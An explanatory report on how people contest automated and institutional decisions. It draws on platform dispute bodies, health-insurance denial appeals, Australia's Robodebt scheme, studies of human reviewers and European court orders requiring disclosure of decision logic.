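Users can also go to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, which took 65 days on average. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases where it could see the disputed content. In 72% of all its decisions, the platform had not sent the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Platforms supplied content least often when accounts had been suspended, doing so in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

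Default decisions do not bind platforms, though they seem to penalize them for withholding evidence. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that after decisions by User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in promoting the system, but that would not explain the gap between TikTok and Meta.

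### Denied health care

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before providing expensive care. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

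The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) studied 19 of these insurers in June 2024. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The insurers reversed 95% of the denials that patients appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) also gives the inspector general's results for two more expensive kinds of care. A denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average.

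People who buy insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, hardly ever appeal denied claims. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied in-network claims and at least 262,982 appeals. Many people may not know their appeal rights. In a 2023 survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

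| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

Among the three kinds of care after a hospital stay, those with higher appeal rates had lower success rates. People with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, so a larger group of appellants would include a higher proportion of weak cases. Three figures can't establish this explanation, because the kinds of care also differ in cost and in how clear the medical criteria are.

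### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

A class action filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023 alleges that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care, is wrong 90% of the time. The claimants base this figure on appealed denials, roughly nine in ten of which were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. Either way, the reversal rate among appealed denials does not show how often the tool is wrong overall.

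Of 1,000 typical Medicare Advantage denials, patients appeal 115 and the insurer reverses 93. Nobody looks again at the other 885. The reversal rate of 80.7% is therefore compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.8%, if all 885 were wrong.

Reversals can still show that an operator made at least a certain number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, express this as

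F ≥ (1 − ε)R

where F is the number of wrong decisions, R is the number the operator reversed, and ε is the share of reversals that did not correct a mistake. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 of them on appeal. It has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of those reversals happened for some other reason. It doesn't matter who chose to appeal, because further appeals could only add to the count.

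In health insurance, ε could be large. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has now sent a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. KFF suggests that a Medicare Advantage insurer that expects few appeals may also prefer to reverse a denial on appeal. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. If a third of the 93 reversals happened for reasons like these, the proven minimum would fall to 62 mistakes.

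To estimate the actual error rate, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. Even then, Agarwal and colleagues count a decision as wrong only if it breaks the platform's own policy, even if the policy itself is bad.

### What people need in order to object

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each received an invented letter from the city where the home was, saying the city had found that they were renting it out illegally. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They could then offer "an explanation for this violation", wording that treated the violation as already established.

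The participants also received an information sheet about the AI system, based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not used. It listed what had raised their risk score, including the street code (+3.87) and the fact that the report against them was anonymous (+2.5). Everyone wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the list did not tell them. One participant wanted "concrete reasoning" instead of numbers. Many also asked which rule they were supposed to have broken.

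An owner with a licence could send it in, but an owner who had never rented the place out would have to prove that no rental had taken place. Some participants began to question the system itself, but only in the second situation. Those who knew a lot about AI then wanted to examine the data or the model, while those who knew little were mostly uninterested because they couldn't see how this would help their case.

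The participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Some thought that challenging the system would work only if many people did it together, since a group could compare cases and spot a repeated error. The participants agreed that the accused person should not be responsible for correcting the system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. Nobody in the study faced a real penalty, and the group included five computer scientists, four engineers and four people with a background in law. People with less education or less time would probably need more help.

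Experts on regulation made a similar distinction between challenging one decision and challenging a system. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 of them to sort 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, and to discuss a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm. The experts thought a description of how the system worked could help a claimant dispute her own result, but that people who wanted to challenge the system collectively also needed to know why it was used. If the agency had designed the system to target vulnerable people, explaining individual results would not help them much. One expert predicted that institutions that handled challenges properly would be "submerged by requests". If so, some institutions have a reason to keep the procedure obscure.

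In April and May 2019, the Australian government asked the public to comment on proposed ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed it. Many submitters wanted an enforceable right, because a company could ignore a voluntary principle. Many also asked for redress, such as a new decision or compensation. Most imagined the procedures people already use against human decisions, starting with an internal review and then going to an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Some warned that these would put too much of the burden on the people harmed, who might never notice discrimination in their own case. The submitters were mainly academics and businesses, so the submissions do not show what welfare claimants would have asked for.

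### Robodebt

At the time of that consultation, the same government was running Robodebt. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match, it sent a letter asking the person to check their income online. If the person did not reply or could not supply the details, the system averaged the annual figure over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

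Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The system could spread her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, count A$500 as income in each, and require her to repay part of her benefits.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters did not explain the averaging and left out the phone number of the helpline set up for these cases. To clear herself, the student would have needed payslips or bank statements that were often several years old. Centrelink had the legal power to get such records from employers, and its staff had previously done so when investigating a mismatch. Robodebt shifted that work to the people accused, and if they couldn't find the evidence, the average counted as proof.

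Individual debts stood because payslips were missing, but the scheme itself survived because the government withheld other evidence from the public. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging in this way would be unlawful unless the legislation changed. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped averaging. Each ruling cancelled only one claimant's debt, and later claimants could not learn about it because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

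Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, but Centrelink then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato then brought a second case. Centrelink had demanded more than A$2,700 from her and taken her tax refund. When it obtained her actual pay records, it put the debt at A$1.48. In November 2019, the government conceded that her original debt had no legal basis.

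By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people based on averaged income, and had collected about A$751 million. It later refunded the money and cancelled the debts. It agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action in 2020, and a further A$475 million in 2025. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". Masterton and the tribunal's successful claimants had their decisions corrected, but counting those corrections would not have shown how large the problem was.

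### Does a human reviewer help?

Robodebt removed people from the process. The usual remedy is to put them back, but this helps only if they do more than confirm the system's output.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors. A short questionnaire is unlikely to have sorted more than 99% of people correctly, so the software's accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the low rate of changes.

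In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found better results among child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

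A reviewer also needs time to look at such evidence. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system that let them reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor formally made every decision but could not have read the patient's file in that time. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up routine payments.

Adding another reviewer may achieve little if that person sees the same file and applies the same standards. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality check. A 2019 study by Ames and others, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that the court above the board sent back the checked decisions about as often as the others. Because the selection was random, differences between the cases probably don't explain this result. Humans made these decisions, but an official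 who reviews an algorithm's refusal from the same file would face much the same problem.

New information can change the result quickly if the operator is willing to consider it. At the dispute body User Rights, the platform receives the complainant's explanation at the start and can reverse its decision before the body rules. Eder and colleagues report that 35.8% of completed cases ended in such a reversal. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. A gap that large suggests that some platforms barely reconsider, though the complainants may have had different kinds of cases.

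The prospect of an outside review may also make the internal review more careful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, which has automatic outside review. They reversed 47% in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal marketplace, neither of which does. The inspector general has suggested that this difference in procedure may partly explain the gap. The three markets also cover different patients and kinds of care, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to procedure.

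### What European courts have ordered operators to disclose

Courts in Europe have had to decide what counts as human review of an automated decision. In 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, surveyed more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and pieces of official guidance on automated decisions. It found that courts and regulators consider not only whether an employee was involved, but also matters such as reporting lines and whether staff had effective training.

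In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. It therefore ordered Uber to tell the drivers about the logic behind the decisions, and rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified saying nothing. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose information about the scores it used to estimate each driver's likelihood of fraud.

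These orders mostly concern the main factors in a decision and how they affected it, which is close to what the Court of Justice later required in Dun & Bradstreet. Public bodies have sometimes had to disclose more. In 2017, an administrative court in Rome ordered Italy's education ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of the program that assigned teachers to schools. Few teachers could have read the code, but a union can hire someone to read it and can use a single error to help all its members.

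An order to disclose doesn't guarantee a usable explanation. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not given two of the drivers the information they were owed.
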